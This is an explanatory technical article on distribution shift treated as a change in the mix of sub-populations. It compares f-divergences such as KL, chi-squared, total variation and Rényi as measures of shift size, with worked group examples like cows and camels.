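# Distribution shift as reweighting of sub-populations, and how to measure its size

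## What does it mean to model distribution shift as a change in the mix of sub-populations?

Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data it is later used on. It is common. A spam filter that took years to develop meets new kinds of spam, and a diagnostic tool from one hospital is used in another with older patients. Storkey and Sugiyama (2007), in *Mixture Regression for Covariate Shift*, thought that the two sets of data probably rarely match. Data can change in any number of ways, so a theory of shift has to restrict which changes it allows. One widely used restriction is to assume that the data always come from the same sub-populations and only the proportions vary.

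Suppose each case consists of an input x, such as a chest X-ray, and a correct answer y, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". A distribution gives the probability of every possible pair (x, y), like an endless supply of cases in which each kind appears at a fixed rate. The loss is the penalty for one prediction, in the simplest version, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Risk is the average loss over a distribution, so with this simple loss it is the error rate. Nobody has the endless supply, so ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training examples, a method called empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that ERM assumes the data the model is used on follow the training distribution.

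When the training and test distributions differ, we can't say how a predictor will perform without further assumptions. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives an example of an assumption that helps. A clinic trains a pneumonia predictor in August, on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the same predictor flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia may well look the same on an X-ray as it did in August and just be more common.

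### The mixture model

The general version of that thought takes K distributions over pairs (x, y), called P_1 to P_K, one for each sub-population or group. Group k supplies a share p_k of the training data and a share q_k of the data in use. Each set of shares is non-negative and sums to 1. Then

training distribution = p_1 P_1 + p_2 P_2 + ... + p_K P_K

distribution in use = q_1 P_1 + q_2 P_2 + ... + q_K P_K

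with the same P_k in both lines. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, state the model in this form. It amounts to a recipe with two steps: pick a group at random according to the shares, then draw a case from that group's distribution. A shift alters the first step and leaves the second alone.

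Now fix a trained model and let R_k be its average loss on group k. A fraction q_k of the cases in use comes from group k, and those cases cost R_k each on average, so the risk in use is

R(q) = q_1 R_1 + q_2 R_2 + ... + q_K R_K.

The risk is linear in q. Moving one percentage point of the data from group i to group j changes the risk by 0.01 × (R_j − R_i), whatever the mix was before. With two groups, the setting of *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026), the risk is a straight line in the minority's share. The K group risks are therefore enough to compute the model's risk under every possible mix, and one can estimate them from held-out training data if the groups are known. If a model has the same risk on every group, shifting the mix does not change its risk.

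The same formula can also be read as a reweighting of the training data. Let w_k = q_k/p_k be the factor by which group k becomes more or less common. Then R(q) is the sum of p_k w_k R_k, which is the risk on the training distribution with every case from group k counted w_k times. The weights always average 1 over the training distribution, because the sum of p_k w_k equals the sum of the q_k, which is 1. One group can therefore gain weight only if another loses some. A shift is thus a list of K weights, and its size depends on how far they lie from 1. f-divergences, which are built from convex functions, summarize this as a single number.

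Groups can overlap, so that the same pair (x, y) could have come from more than one of them. If the data record each case's group, w_k is exactly the ratio of the new probability to the old one, as Hu and colleagues note. If the group isn't recorded, the ratio for a given (x, y) is an average of the w_k, weighted by the chance that the case came from each group, so overlap makes the ratios differ less than the w_k do.

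### Where the idea came from

Storkey and Sugiyama distinguished three kinds of shift. In the first, the distribution of the inputs x changes but the relation of y to x does not. In the second, the frequencies of the answers y change but the distribution of inputs for each answer does not. In the third, which they called "latent prior probability change", the frequencies of some hidden variable r change while the distribution of (x, y) for each value of r stays the same. This is the mixture model, with r as the group. They thought it could "arguably" cover most situations, provided r incorporates what is known about the problem. Their version was a little looser than the one above, since it included a separate set of sources that occur only in the training data.

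Storkey returned to the idea in the opening chapter of Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues' *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), where he called it "source component shift" and suggested that it may be the most common form of shift. In one of his examples, several factories make a product, and each factory's share of the supply varies with the retailer. In another, traffic on a university network changes over the year as groups of students come and go. He also showed that sample selection bias, where some cases are more likely than others to enter the training set, can be rewritten as a change of mix by treating all cases with the same chance of selection as one source. He did not find this very natural, because selection bias comes from how people gather the data rather than from a change in what causes the data.

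Hu and colleagues applied the model to robust training, which minimises the risk under the worst distribution in some set. Earlier methods had let the weight of each data point vary separately, which Hu and colleagues proved is too much freedom to be useful for classification. They therefore made all the points in a group share one weight. Storkey and Sugiyama had treated the groups as hidden sources for an algorithm to infer. In Hu and colleagues' method, the groups are an assumption the user makes by sorting the training data by class, by sub-category (such as types A, B and C of flu) or by the time and place of collection.

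Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, then applied the scheme to large neural networks and allowed the deployment data to be any mixture of the groups. This kind of change is now usually called "subpopulation shift". Recent papers such as Wang, Li and colleagues' *ProME* (2026) and Pan, Wang and colleagues' *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) take the definition largely as given.

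### Label shift, covariate shift and spurious correlation

Several kinds of shift that have separate literatures turn out to be the mixture model with different choices of group.

If the groups are the classes, the result is label shift. P_k is then the distribution of inputs that go with answer k, and w_k is the new frequency of that answer divided by the old. In the pneumonia example, if the true rate in January were 5%, the weight on pneumonia cases would be 50 and the weight on everyone else about 0.95. (The true rate may well be higher, as Lipton and colleagues remark, because a predictor that learned when the disease was rare will tend to miss doubtful cases.)

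Covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each answer given the input does not, needs a different grouping. We can divide the input space into cells and define group k as all cases whose input falls into cell k. The weight w_k is then the ratio of new to old input frequencies. Shimodaira proposed in 2000 to reweight training examples by this ratio. For continuous inputs, reweighting the groups describes the shift exactly only if the ratio is constant within each cell. Otherwise it is an approximation that improves as the cells shrink.

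These two groupings of the same data can contradict each other. Take a predictor whose only input is whether the patient coughs. In an epidemic, label shift implies that a cough becomes stronger evidence of pneumonia, while covariate shift implies that the probability of pneumonia given a cough does not change. A choice of groups is therefore a hypothesis about what causes what. Label shift suits problems where the answer causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms, and covariate shift suits problems where the input causes the answer. Some problems fit neither, such as the one Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025) consider in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*, where a diagnosis is based on both demographic features and symptoms. Disease does not cause a patient's age, and symptoms do not cause the disease. They therefore group patients by both demographic category and disease status,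 and assume that the distribution of symptoms within each group is the same in, for example, a rural clinic and a general hospital.

Pairs of this kind also describe spurious correlation, where a feature is correlated with the answer in the training data but has nothing to do with it. Cheng and colleagues use the example of cows, which mostly stand on grass in photographs, and camels, which mostly stand on sand. A model can score well by using the background to identify the animal. If each group is a pair of animal and background, a weaker correlation is a change in the groups' shares of the data. Kim and colleagues give the exact relationship for two equally common classes and an attribute with two values. If the class and the attribute agree in a share ρ of cases, their correlation is 2ρ − 1.

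Kim and colleagues also show why the rare groups tend to have high risk. Let R_1 be the risk where class and attribute agree and R_2 the risk where they disagree, and suppose that training finds the model that minimizes ρR_1 + (1 − ρ)R_2. If we take the best model for some ρ and the best model for a larger ρ, each does at least as well as the other on its own mix. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling shows that R_2 − R_1 is at least as large for the second model as for the first. So a stronger correlation in training can raise the minority's risk relative to the majority's, but cannot lower it. The training shares are the starting point of the shift, and they also shape the model.

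A model's average accuracy can be much higher than its accuracy on its worst group, as with the Waterbirds benchmark. Sagawa and colleagues built the benchmark by pasting photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water and land. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show waterbirds on land. A network they trained in the ordinary way reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

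Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, put these cases into one scheme. They split an input into core features, which indicate the class, and attributes, which need not. The probability of a class given the input is then a product of three factors: one for the core features, one for how typical the attribute is of the class, and one for how common the class is. They hold the first factor fixed. Class imbalance, which is label shift from lopsided training data to even test data, affects the last factor. Spurious correlation affects the attribute factor, as does attribute imbalance, where some attributes are merely rare in training. In the fourth type, attribute generalisation, the data in use contain an attribute that the training data lacked. Real data sets usually combine several types.

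### The two assumptions

Attribute generalisation does not fit the mixture model, which assumes that no new group appears, so p_k must be above zero wherever q_k is. If p_k is zero where q_k is not, w_k is infinite, no reweighting of the training data can match the data in use, and the training data contain no information about R_k. This happens in NICO++, one of the twelve data sets that Yang and colleagues examined, where the smallest group has no training images. A group that disappears causes no problem, because its weight is zero.

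Whether a group counts as new can depend on how we define the groups. Storkey and Sugiyama trained on cars from one region and tried to predict the fuel consumption of cars from another. All the test cars belong to a new group if we group cars by origin. But if we instead group them by hidden clusters of similar cars, the training and test sets may well share groups, and the methods that allowed for a shift did predict better than a standard method that ignored it.

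The second assumption is that nothing changes within a group, and I would expect it to fail more often.

A hospital that replaces its X-ray machine changes every P_k at once, and no choice of q can represent that. The failure is subtler in a second simulation by Kim and colleagues, where the answer is a number and the groups depend on a binary attribute and on whether the number is negative. They made some groups rarer by shifting the average of the numbers, but they acknowledge that this also changed which numbers are typical inside each group.

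Splitting the groups more finely often helps. If the patients in a group have grown older, dividing the group into age bands turns the change within the group into a change in the bands' shares. But finer groups contain fewer examples, so estimates of R_k get worse and the training data is more likely to miss a group entirely. Another option is to allow for some change within the groups as well, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) does. Labelled data from actual use provides a partial check, because if a fixed model's error rate on a group has changed by more than chance would explain, that group's distribution has changed.

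### An example with four groups

The group shares in this example come from the main simulation of Kim and colleagues, where two common groups each make up 45% of the training data and two rare groups each make up 5%, while all four have equal shares of 25% at test time. The animals and backgrounds are only there to help picture the groups, and the group risks are invented.

| Group | p_k | q_k | w_k | R_k | p_k R_k | q_k R_k |
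|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: cows on grass | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.0125 |
| 2: camels on sand | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.0450 | 0.0250 |
| 3: cows on sand | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.0150 | 0.0750 |
| 4: camels on grass | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.0200 | 0.1000 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | | 0.1025 | 0.2125 |

The risk rises from 0.1025 to 0.2125. If these are error rates, the model goes from about one mistake in ten predictions to more than one in five, although neither the model nor any group has changed. The two rare groups account for about a third of the risk in training and more than four fifths of it after the shift. A shift in the other direction, with half the data in each of the first two groups, would lower the risk to 0.075.

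Half of the animals are cows and half of the pictures show grass, both before and after the shift, so checking only the class frequencies or only the background frequencies would not reveal it. The correlation between animal and background drops from 0.8 to 0. This is not label shift, because the mix of backgrounds among cow pictures has changed. In the simulation, where the features are noisy, it is not covariate shift either, because the feature that represents the background provides evidence about the class in training but not at test time.

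The invented risks are fairly mild. When Kim and colleagues ran TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, on this simulation, its accuracy averaged about 66% over the four groups and was about 31% on the worst one, an error rate of 0.69. The weights are also modest compared with the weight of about 21 that waterbirds on land would need for the four groups of Waterbirds to have equal shares.

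## How do convex functions put a number on a change in group weights?

An f-divergence turns the list of weights w_k = q_k/p_k into one number. It applies a function φ to each weight and averages the results over the training shares:

D(q‖p) = p_1 φ(q_1/p_1) + p_2 φ(q_2/p_2) + ... + p_K φ(q_K/p_K).

The function φ, called the generator, must be convex and satisfy φ(1) = 0. Different generators give different divergences. Hu and colleagues use this formula to limit how far the group weights can move. Since all cases in group k share the ratio w_k, the sum over K groups equals the divergence between the two full distributions of inputs, answers and group labels. If we know the group shares, we can compute this divergence without estimating anything about images or symptoms.

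The condition φ(1) = 0 means that an unchanged group adds nothing, so the divergence is zero when there is no shift.

A function φ is convex if its graph never bends downwards, though it may be straight. The weights always average 1 over the training data. If φ is convex, the average of φ(w_k) is at least φ of the average weight, which is φ(1) = 0. The divergence is therefore never negative, and spreading the weights further from 1 in the same proportions never lowers it. With a curve that bends downwards, such as √w − 1, any shift would give a negative total. For the divergence to be zero only when there is no shift, φ must also have a bend or a corner at 1. With a straight line such as φ(w) = w − 1, the rises and falls in the weights cancel exactly, so every shift has size zero.

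Alfréd Rényi introduced divergences of this kind in 1961. Csiszár and Morimoto, each in 1963, and Ali and Silvey in 1966 studied them independently.

### The main divergences

The last column of this table applies each formula to the cow and camel example, where two groups each fall from 45% to 25% and two each rise from 5% to 25%. The weights are 0.56 for the common groups and 5 for the rare ones. Logarithms are natural, and "abs" means absolute value.

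| Measure | φ(w) | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½ abs(w − 1) | ½ × sum of abs(q_k − p_k) | 0.40 |
| Pearson chi-squared | (w − 1)² | sum of (q_k − p_k)²/p_k | 1.78 |
| Kullback–Leibler, KL(q‖p) | w log w | sum of q_k log(q_k/p_k) | 0.511 |
| Reverse KL, KL(p‖q) | −log w | sum of p_k log(p_k/q_k) | 0.368 |
| Squared Hellinger | 1 − √w | 1 − sum of √(p_k q_k) | 0.106 |
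| Cap at 1/α | 0 up to 1/α, infinite beyond | 0 if every w_k is at most 1/α, otherwise infinite | 0 if α is at most 0.2, otherwise infinite |

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) defines total variation, the easiest to picture, as the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under two distributions. In the example, the probability that a case comes from a rare group changes the most, rising from 0.10 to 0.50, so the total variation is 0.40. Equivalently, 40% of the cases would have to change group to turn the old mix into the new one.

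Pearson chi-squared is the variance of the weights over the training data. Each common group contributes 0.45 × 0.44² = 0.09 and each rare group contributes 0.05 × 4² = 0.8, so the rare groups account for 90% of the chi-squared value, but only half of the total variation distance.

KL(q‖p) is the average of log w_k over the cases encountered in use. Half of those cases have weight 0.56 and half have weight 5, so the average is 0.511. Squared Hellinger distance measures how little the two sets of shares overlap. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when no group appears in both.

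The cap only separates permitted shifts from forbidden ones. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) explain in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that it permits any distribution that makes up at least a fraction α of the training distribution. In the example, the largest weight is 5, so α can be as high as 0.2. We can check this by taking 5% of the training data from each of the four groups, which includes every case in the two rare groups. The result is a fifth of the training data, with all four groups equally common. Because this φ is flat around 1, the cap assigns a size of zero to many shifts that do change the group weights.

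Conventions vary, so the same divergence can have different values in different papers. Sason's *On f-Divergences* (2018) leaves out the ½ in total variation, which would make the example's total variation 0.80. Duchi and Namkoong put a ½ in front of chi-squared, which would make the example's chi-squared 0.89. Other differences don't change the value. Many authors write the KL generator as w log w − w + 1, but as Sason notes, two generators give the same divergence whenever they differ by a multiple of w − 1, because that term averages to zero. The advantage of the longer form is that no group's contribution is negative, whereas with w log w each common group in the example contributes −0.147.

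### Why the direction of KL matters

KL(q‖p) and KL(p‖q) average the logarithm of the same ratio, apart from its sign, over different data. In the example, the rare groups make up half of the cases in use, which KL(q‖p) averages over, but only a tenth of the training cases, which KL(p‖q) averages over. The growth of the rare groups therefore counts for more in KL(q‖p), so KL(q‖p) is larger here.

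The gap between KL(q‖p) and KL(p‖q) becomes infinite when a group's share is zero in only one of the two distributions. Suppose the training data consist of two equal groups and a third group then appears, making up 10% of the data in use and leaving the others with 45% each. KL(q‖p) is infinite, while KL(p‖q) is only log(1/0.9), or about 0.105. If the third group instead starts at 10% and disappears, the two values swap.

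For predicting how a model will perform, KL(q‖p) seems the better fit, because the risk becomes unknown when a new group appears but not when an existing one vanishes. KL(p‖q) is suited to judging which shares could plausibly have produced the training sample. If 100 training cases split 45, 45, 5 and 5 across four groups, they are exp(−100 × 0.368), or about 10⁻¹⁶, times as probable under equal shares as under the observed shares. Kuhn and colleagues call the set of distributions with KL(p‖q) below some limit a likelihood set, because the observed data remain likely enough under each of them.

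Kuhn and colleagues show that swapping p and q in any f-divergence gives another f-divergence, with generator w φ(1/w) in place of φ(w). The swap turns w log w into −log w, and Pearson chi-squared into Neyman chi-squared, which divides by q_k instead of p_k and is 0.64 in the example. Total variation and squared Hellinger do not change.

Whether a new group makes a divergence infinite depends on how fast φ grows. The group contributes its new share multiplied by the limit of φ(w)/w as w grows. That limit is infinite for KL(q‖p) and Pearson chi-squared, but ½ for total variation. In *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026) restrict φ to functions that grow faster than any straight line, so a new group always makes the divergence infinite. They point out that their approach does not need this restriction.

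### Two families

Most of these measures belong to the Cressie–Read family, which has one adjustable number β:

φ_β(w) = (w^β − βw + β − 1) / (β(β − 1)).

The formula divides by zero at β = 0 and β = 1, but its limits there are KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p), respectively. The family gives half of Pearson chi-squared at β = 2, four times squared Hellinger at β = ½, and half of Neyman chi-squared at β = −1. A larger β makes φ steeper for large weights. In the example, the divergence rises from 0.32 at β = −1 to 0.368 at β = 0, 0.422 at β = ½, 0.511 at β = 1, and 0.889 at β = 2.

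Rényi divergence of order β is

(1/(β − 1)) × log(p_1 w_1^β + ... + p_K w_K^β).

The Rényi divergence takes a logarithm outside the sum, so it isn't an f-divergence. But for each order β other than 0 and 1, it is a one-to-one function of the Cressie–Read divergence with the same β, so a bound on one is equivalent to some bound on the other. As β approaches 1, the Rényi divergence approaches KL(q‖p).

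Rényi divergence is the logarithm of an average weight over the cases met in use, and its order determines the type of average. In the example, half of these cases have weight 0.56 and half have weight 5. The divergence of order 1 is the logarithm of their geometric mean, 1.67, which is 0.511. The divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of their ordinary mean, 2.78, which is 1.02. As the order goes to infinity, only the largest weight matters, and the divergence approaches log 5, or 1.61. Capping the weights at 1/α is therefore the same as limiting the Rényi divergence of infinite order to at most log(1/α), as Duchi and Namkoong note.

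### Rare groups and common groups

The choice of measure matters because measures do not all rank shifts in the same order. For example, consider two shifts, each in data with two groups. In the first, one group grows from 50% to 52% of the data, and in the second, one group grows from 0.1% to 2.1%. Both shifts move two percentage points of the data from one group to the other.

| Measure | 50% to 52% | 0.1% to 2.1% |
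|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.0002 | 0.0065 |
| KL(p‖q) | 0.0008 | 0.017 |
| KL(q‖p) | 0.0008 | 0.044 |
| Pearson chi-squared | 0.0016 | 0.40 |
| Largest weight | 1.04 | 21 |

The two shifts are equally large by total variation, but the second is 55 times as large by KL(q‖p) and 250 times as large by chi-squared. This is because KL and chi-squared divide by p_k, and the same two percentage points are a 4% increase for the common group and a 21-fold increase for the rare one.

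Both answers are valid. If the gap in risk between the groups is the same, both two-point shifts change a given model's average risk equally. But the training data contain far less evidence about a group that supplies one case in a thousand, and the model's risk on that group may well be higher to begin with. A measure that divides by p_k reflects how little evidence there is about the cases that have become more common.

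### Small shifts

In the first column of the table, both versions of KL are half of chi-squared and squared Hellinger is an eighth of it, because nearly all the smooth divergences are multiples of chi-squared when the weights are close to 1.

The proof takes a few lines, which *Generalized Symmetric Divergence Measures and Metric Spaces* sets out for discrete distributions. Near w = 1, a smooth generator is approximately

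φ(w) ≈ φ(1) + φ'(1)(w − 1) + ½ φ''(1)(w − 1)²,

where φ'(1) is the slope at 1 and φ''(1) is the curvature. Multiply by p_k and add up over the groups. The first term is zero because φ(1) = 0. The second is zero because the weights average 1. What remains is

D(q‖p) ≈ (φ''(1)/2) × chi-squared.

The curvature is 1 for both versions of KL, 2 for chi-squared and ¼ for squared Hellinger, which gives factors of ½, 1 and ⅛ respectively. Every member of the Cressie–Read family has curvature 1, so the choice of β makes almost no difference for a small enough shift. *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences* (2015) points out that the direction stops mattering as well. *Divergence Inequalities with Applications in Ergodic Theory* (2024) calls chi-squared "in some sense particularly central" among the f-divergences because of this common behaviour.

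In a numerical check, *GANs with Conditional Independence Graphs* (2020) compares a standard normal distribution with a copy whose density is multiplied by 1 + ε sin(x), for ε between 0 and 0.01. Once rescaled by curvature, the common divergences other than total variation agree with chi-squared up to an error of order ε³.

The approximation fails for total variation because its generator has a corner at w = 1, where the second derivative doesn't exist. Halving every change in the shares halves total variation but divides chi-squared by four. The approximation also fails for the cap, which is zero for small shifts and then jumps to infinity.

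For smooth generators, the approximation fails when some weight is far from 1. The version of the result in *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015) requires the largest ratio of new to old probability to approach 1, which a small total variation does not guarantee. When a group rises from 0.1% to 2.1%, the approximation gives a KL(q‖p) of 0.20, more than four times the true value of 0.044. In the example with four groups, it gives 0.89 for both versions of KL, while the true values are 0.511 and 0.368.

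With a fixed list of groups that all appear in training, the approximation becomes accurate only when the changes are small compared with the share of the rarest group affected. If the 0.1% group rises to just 0.11%, the prediction for KL(q‖p) is about 3% too high. The same change would be negligible in a group of ordinary size. So in data with very rare groups, a shift that looks small in percentage points can still be large enough for the choice of divergence to matter.

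### Choosing by how concentrated the shift is

Hu and colleagues suggest choosing between KL and Pearson chi-squared according to how concentrated one expects the shift to be. The chi-squared generator grows with the square of the weight, so a limit on chi-squared makes it hard for a few small groups to receive very large weights. The KL generator, w log w, grows more slowly, so a limit on KL allows such weights more easily. One would therefore choose KL when expecting a few rare groups to become much more common, and chi-squared when expecting a milder change across many groups.

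The effect is easy to calculate for a single group if all the others shrink in proportion. Hu and colleagues set the limit at 0.5 for both divergences in their experiments, which lets a group with 1% of the training data rise to about 22% under KL(q‖p), but only to about 8% under chi-squared. Part of this gap arises because chi-squared is about twice KL for small shifts. For a fairer comparison, this table uses limits of 0.5 for KL and 1 for chi-squared. It also includes a total variation limit of 0.2 and a cap of 5 for contrast.

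| Limit | Highest share for a group that starts at 1% | Highest share for a group that starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| KL(q‖p) at most 0.5 | 22% | 95% |
| Chi-squared at most 1 | 11% | 100% |
| Total variation at most 0.2 | 21% | 70% |
| No weight above 5 | 5% | 100% |

The advice holds for the rare group, which can still grow twice as far under KL as under chi-squared. The order reverses for the common group, which can take over the data completely under chi-squared but not under KL. Duchi and Namkoong's remark that a steeper generator makes the set of permitted shifts smaller is therefore a good guide to shifts with very large weights, but it isn't true of every shift. Total variation allows any group to gain the same number of percentage points, while the cap allows any group to grow by the same factor, up to all the data.

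Hu and colleagues offer their advice as a qualitative comparison and did not test it directly. When they trained classifiers with each divergence, the results showed a similar pattern. Duchi and Namkoong do not recommend a particular generator, and call a general theory of how to choose one an important open question. Şen and colleagues base the choice on what is wrong with the data. For samples that contain outliers, they suggest total variation with a limit that reflects the fraction of outliers. This makes sense when one knows roughly how many cases are affected but not which groups they will come from. If one knows instead that no group is likely to become more than, say, five times as common, that is a direct reason to use the cap.

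## What properties should a measure of shift size have?

The obvious way to compare two lists of shares is Euclidean (straight-line) distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each share. In the cow and camel example, each of the four shares changes by 0.20, so the distance is √(4 × 0.04) = 0.40. The main argument for using an f-divergence instead concerns what happens when somebody redraws the list of groups, which matters here because users usually choose the groups themselves.

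### Merging groups

Merging two groups into one should not increase the measured size of a shift, because merging discards information about the shift. Sahasrabuddhe and Lambiotte (2026), in *From First Principles to Multi-scale Decomposition*, want the same from measures of residential segregation. Analysts often combine ethnic groups into broader ones, and doing so should not make two neighbourhoods look more different.

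Every f-divergence has this property, and the proof needs only convexity. If we merge groups i and j, the new group has the share p_i + p_j in training and q_i + q_j in use, so its weight is

(q_i + q_j)/(p_i + p_j) = (p_i w_i + p_j w_j)/(p_i + p_j).

This is an average of w_i and w_j. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function's values, so

(p_i + p_j) φ(merged weight) ≤ p_i φ(w_i) + p_j φ(w_j).

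The left side is the merged group's contribution to the divergence, and the right side is the two groups' combined contribution before the merge. The other terms in the sum don't change, so merging cannot increase the divergence. The divergence stays the same if w_i = w_j, and if the graph of φ has no straight stretches, the divergence decreases in every other case.

Both extremes occur in the example. Merging cows on grass with cows on sand, and camels on sand with camels on grass, hides the shift completely. Half of the animals are cows before and after the shift, so both weights are 1 and every f-divergence is 0. If we instead merge the two common groups, which both have weight 0.56, and separately merge the two rare groups, which both have weight 5, the shares go from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.50 each. This merger does not change any f-divergence. For example, KL(q‖p) is still 0.511. But the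 Euclidean distance rises from 0.40 to √(0.16 + 0.16) = 0.57, although merging only discards information.

A measured size therefore always belongs to a particular list of groups, and a coarse list gives a lower bound on what a finer one would show. When we merge groups, the original KL(q‖p) equals the divergence between the merged shares plus the average divergence inside the merged groups, weighted by their shares in use. The merger loses exactly the second part. When we merge by animal, the first part is 0. Within each animal, the backgrounds go from a 90/10 split to a 50/50 split, which has a KL divergence of 0.511, so the merger loses all of the shift. Sahasrabuddhe and Lambiotte use a decomposition of this kind to find where a coarse map loses detail. In their invented example, merging four cities into two districts loses 22.7% of the information, and 20.9 percentage points of that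 come from the one district whose cities have very different populations.

### Splitting groups, and renaming them

Suppose instead that we divide the pictures of camels on sand by whether they were taken on an odd or an even date, and that both parts have the same weight. This division adds no information about the shift, so the shift's size should not change. An f-divergence has this property too. If the parts have training shares a p_k and (1 − a) p_k, their total contribution is a p_k φ(w_k) + (1 − a) p_k φ(w_k) = p_k φ(w_k), the same as that of the undivided group.

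Splitting each of the four groups into 100 parts of equal weight reduces the Euclidean distance from 0.40 to 0.04, and further splitting can make it as small as one likes. A developer who had promised to keep shifts below some Euclidean limit could therefore do so just by splitting groups by irrelevant characteristics.

Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) call this property "sufficiency" in *Information Measures*. They require the divergence to stay the same when the cases are relabelled without losing information about which of the two distributions a case came from.

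Any random relabelling is a split followed by a merge. Suppose a case from group k receives the label l with a probability that is the same in training and in use, as when an imperfect classifier guesses the group. We first split each group by the labels its cases receive. Every part of group k has the weight w_k, so the size of the shift does not change. We then merge all parts with the same label, which cannot increase the size. The general rule that processing two distributions in the same way never moves them further apart is called the data processing inequality. *Divergence Inequalities with Applications in Ergodic Theory* traces it to the idea that altering an object that encodes information can only lose some of that information.

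Classification errors can make a shift look much smaller than it is. Suppose a classifier labels pictures as belonging to a rare or a common group and is right 80% of the time for both groups. It labels 26% of the training pictures and 50% of the pictures in use as rare. KL(q‖p) between these label frequencies is 0.13, about a quarter of the true value of 0.511.

A measure of shift size that obeys the data processing inequality must not depend on the groups' names, as Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019) note in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*. Renaming the groups cannot increase the size, and neither can restoring the old names, so the size must stay the same.

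A measure that stays the same when groups are relabeled is easy to defend when the groups are plain categories, but harder to defend when some groups resemble each other. Suppose the groups are age bands, and children under ten and people in their seventies are equally common in training. Shifting a tenth of the patients from the sixties band to the seventies band then has the same size as shifting them to the under-ten band. If that is unacceptable, the measure must account for how far apart the groups are, as transport distances do.

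### When nobody records the groups

The data processing inequality also connects the group weights with the data themselves. Treat the pair (x, y) as the label. A case from group k receives the label (x, y) with the probability that P_k assigns to it, and the mixture model assumes that P_k is the same in training and in use. So this is a random relabelling, and

divergence between the two data distributions ≤ D(q‖p).

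*On w-mixtures* (2017) states this bound for mixtures with shared components. The two sides are equal if the groups do not overlap. If all the groups have the same distribution, the left side is 0 however the weights change, but the shift is then also harmless.

A limit on the shift in group weights is therefore also a limit on the shift in the data, but the converse does not hold. For example, a small divergence between unlabelled X-rays from two years does not show that the mix of patients is nearly the same, because X-rays from different groups may look similar.

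The bound also limits KL between such mixtures to at most log(1/ε) if no share falls below ε, as *On w-mixtures* shows. The smallest training share in the example is 0.05, so no change in the mix of these four groups can have a KL(q‖p) above log 20 (about 3.0). KL would reach that limit only if one of the rare groups made up all of the data.

### Zero only for no shift

A measure of shift size should be positive for every real shift, because a measure that assigns zero to a shift cannot be used to detect it. Among the main divergences, only the cap on the weights assigns zero to real shifts.

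This failure does no harm if only the set of permitted shifts matters, because a measure that has the property can give the same set. The cap is equivalent to a limit on the logarithm of the largest weight, which is the Rényi divergence of infinite order. That logarithm is zero only when q = p, because weights that average 1 cannot all be at most 1 unless they all equal 1.

### Convexity and quasi-convexity

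If a clinic sees one mix of patients on weekdays and another at weekends, its data for the whole week are a blend of the two. A measure is convex in q if the shift size of a blend is never more than the weighted average of the two separate shift sizes, using the same weights as the blend. Every f-divergence is convex in q, because each term p_k φ(q_k/p_k) is a convex function of q_k and sums of convex functions are convex.

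Quasi-convexity is weaker, requiring only that the size of a blend is at most the larger of the two mixes' sizes. This is equivalent to requiring every divergence ball to be convex, so if two mixes lie within δ of the training mix, all their blends do too. That seems a natural property for a set of shifts to prepare for. Including the blends also doesn't raise a given model's worst-case risk, because risk is linear in q and a blend can't be riskier than both of its component mixes.

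*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) reports that Rényi divergence of order above 1 is quasi-convex but not convex in q. At order 2, it equals log(1 + chi-squared). Chi-squared is convex, and taking a logarithm preserves the order of the sizes, so the balls remain convex. But the logarithm also compresses large values, which can make the divergence itself non-convex.

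For example, suppose a rare group makes up 1% of the training data. If its share stays at 1% after the shift, the order-2 divergence is 0. If its share rises to 100%, the divergence is log 100, or 4.61. Halfway between, at 50.5%, the divergence is 3.25, which is above the average of the two endpoints (2.30) but below 4.61. Chi-squared is 0, 99 and 24.75 at the same three points, so its halfway value is below the average of its endpoints (49.5).

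Quasi-convexity is enough for methods that look for the riskiest mix within a size limit. Full convexity matters for methods that instead subtract a penalty proportional to the size and look for the mix that maximises R(q) − λD(q‖p). If D is convex, a search that steadily increases this quantity ends at the best mix, but with the order-2 Rényi divergence it can end at a worse one. For example, suppose the rare group's risk is 0.4 higher than that of the other cases, and λ is 0.1. The penalised risk then has one peak where the group's share is about 3% and another at 100%. A search that starts above 49% ends at the second peak, which is about 0.07 lower than the first. Penalising chi-squared instead avoids this problem because chi-squared is convex, and a limit on one measure is equivalent to a limit on the other.

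### Limits and new groups

Lower semicontinuity, the most technical of the usual requirements, means that the size cannot jump up at a limit. If a sequence of mixes approaches some mix q, the size of q is at most the value that their sizes approach. The balls then include their boundaries, so one of the permitted mixes is the worst.

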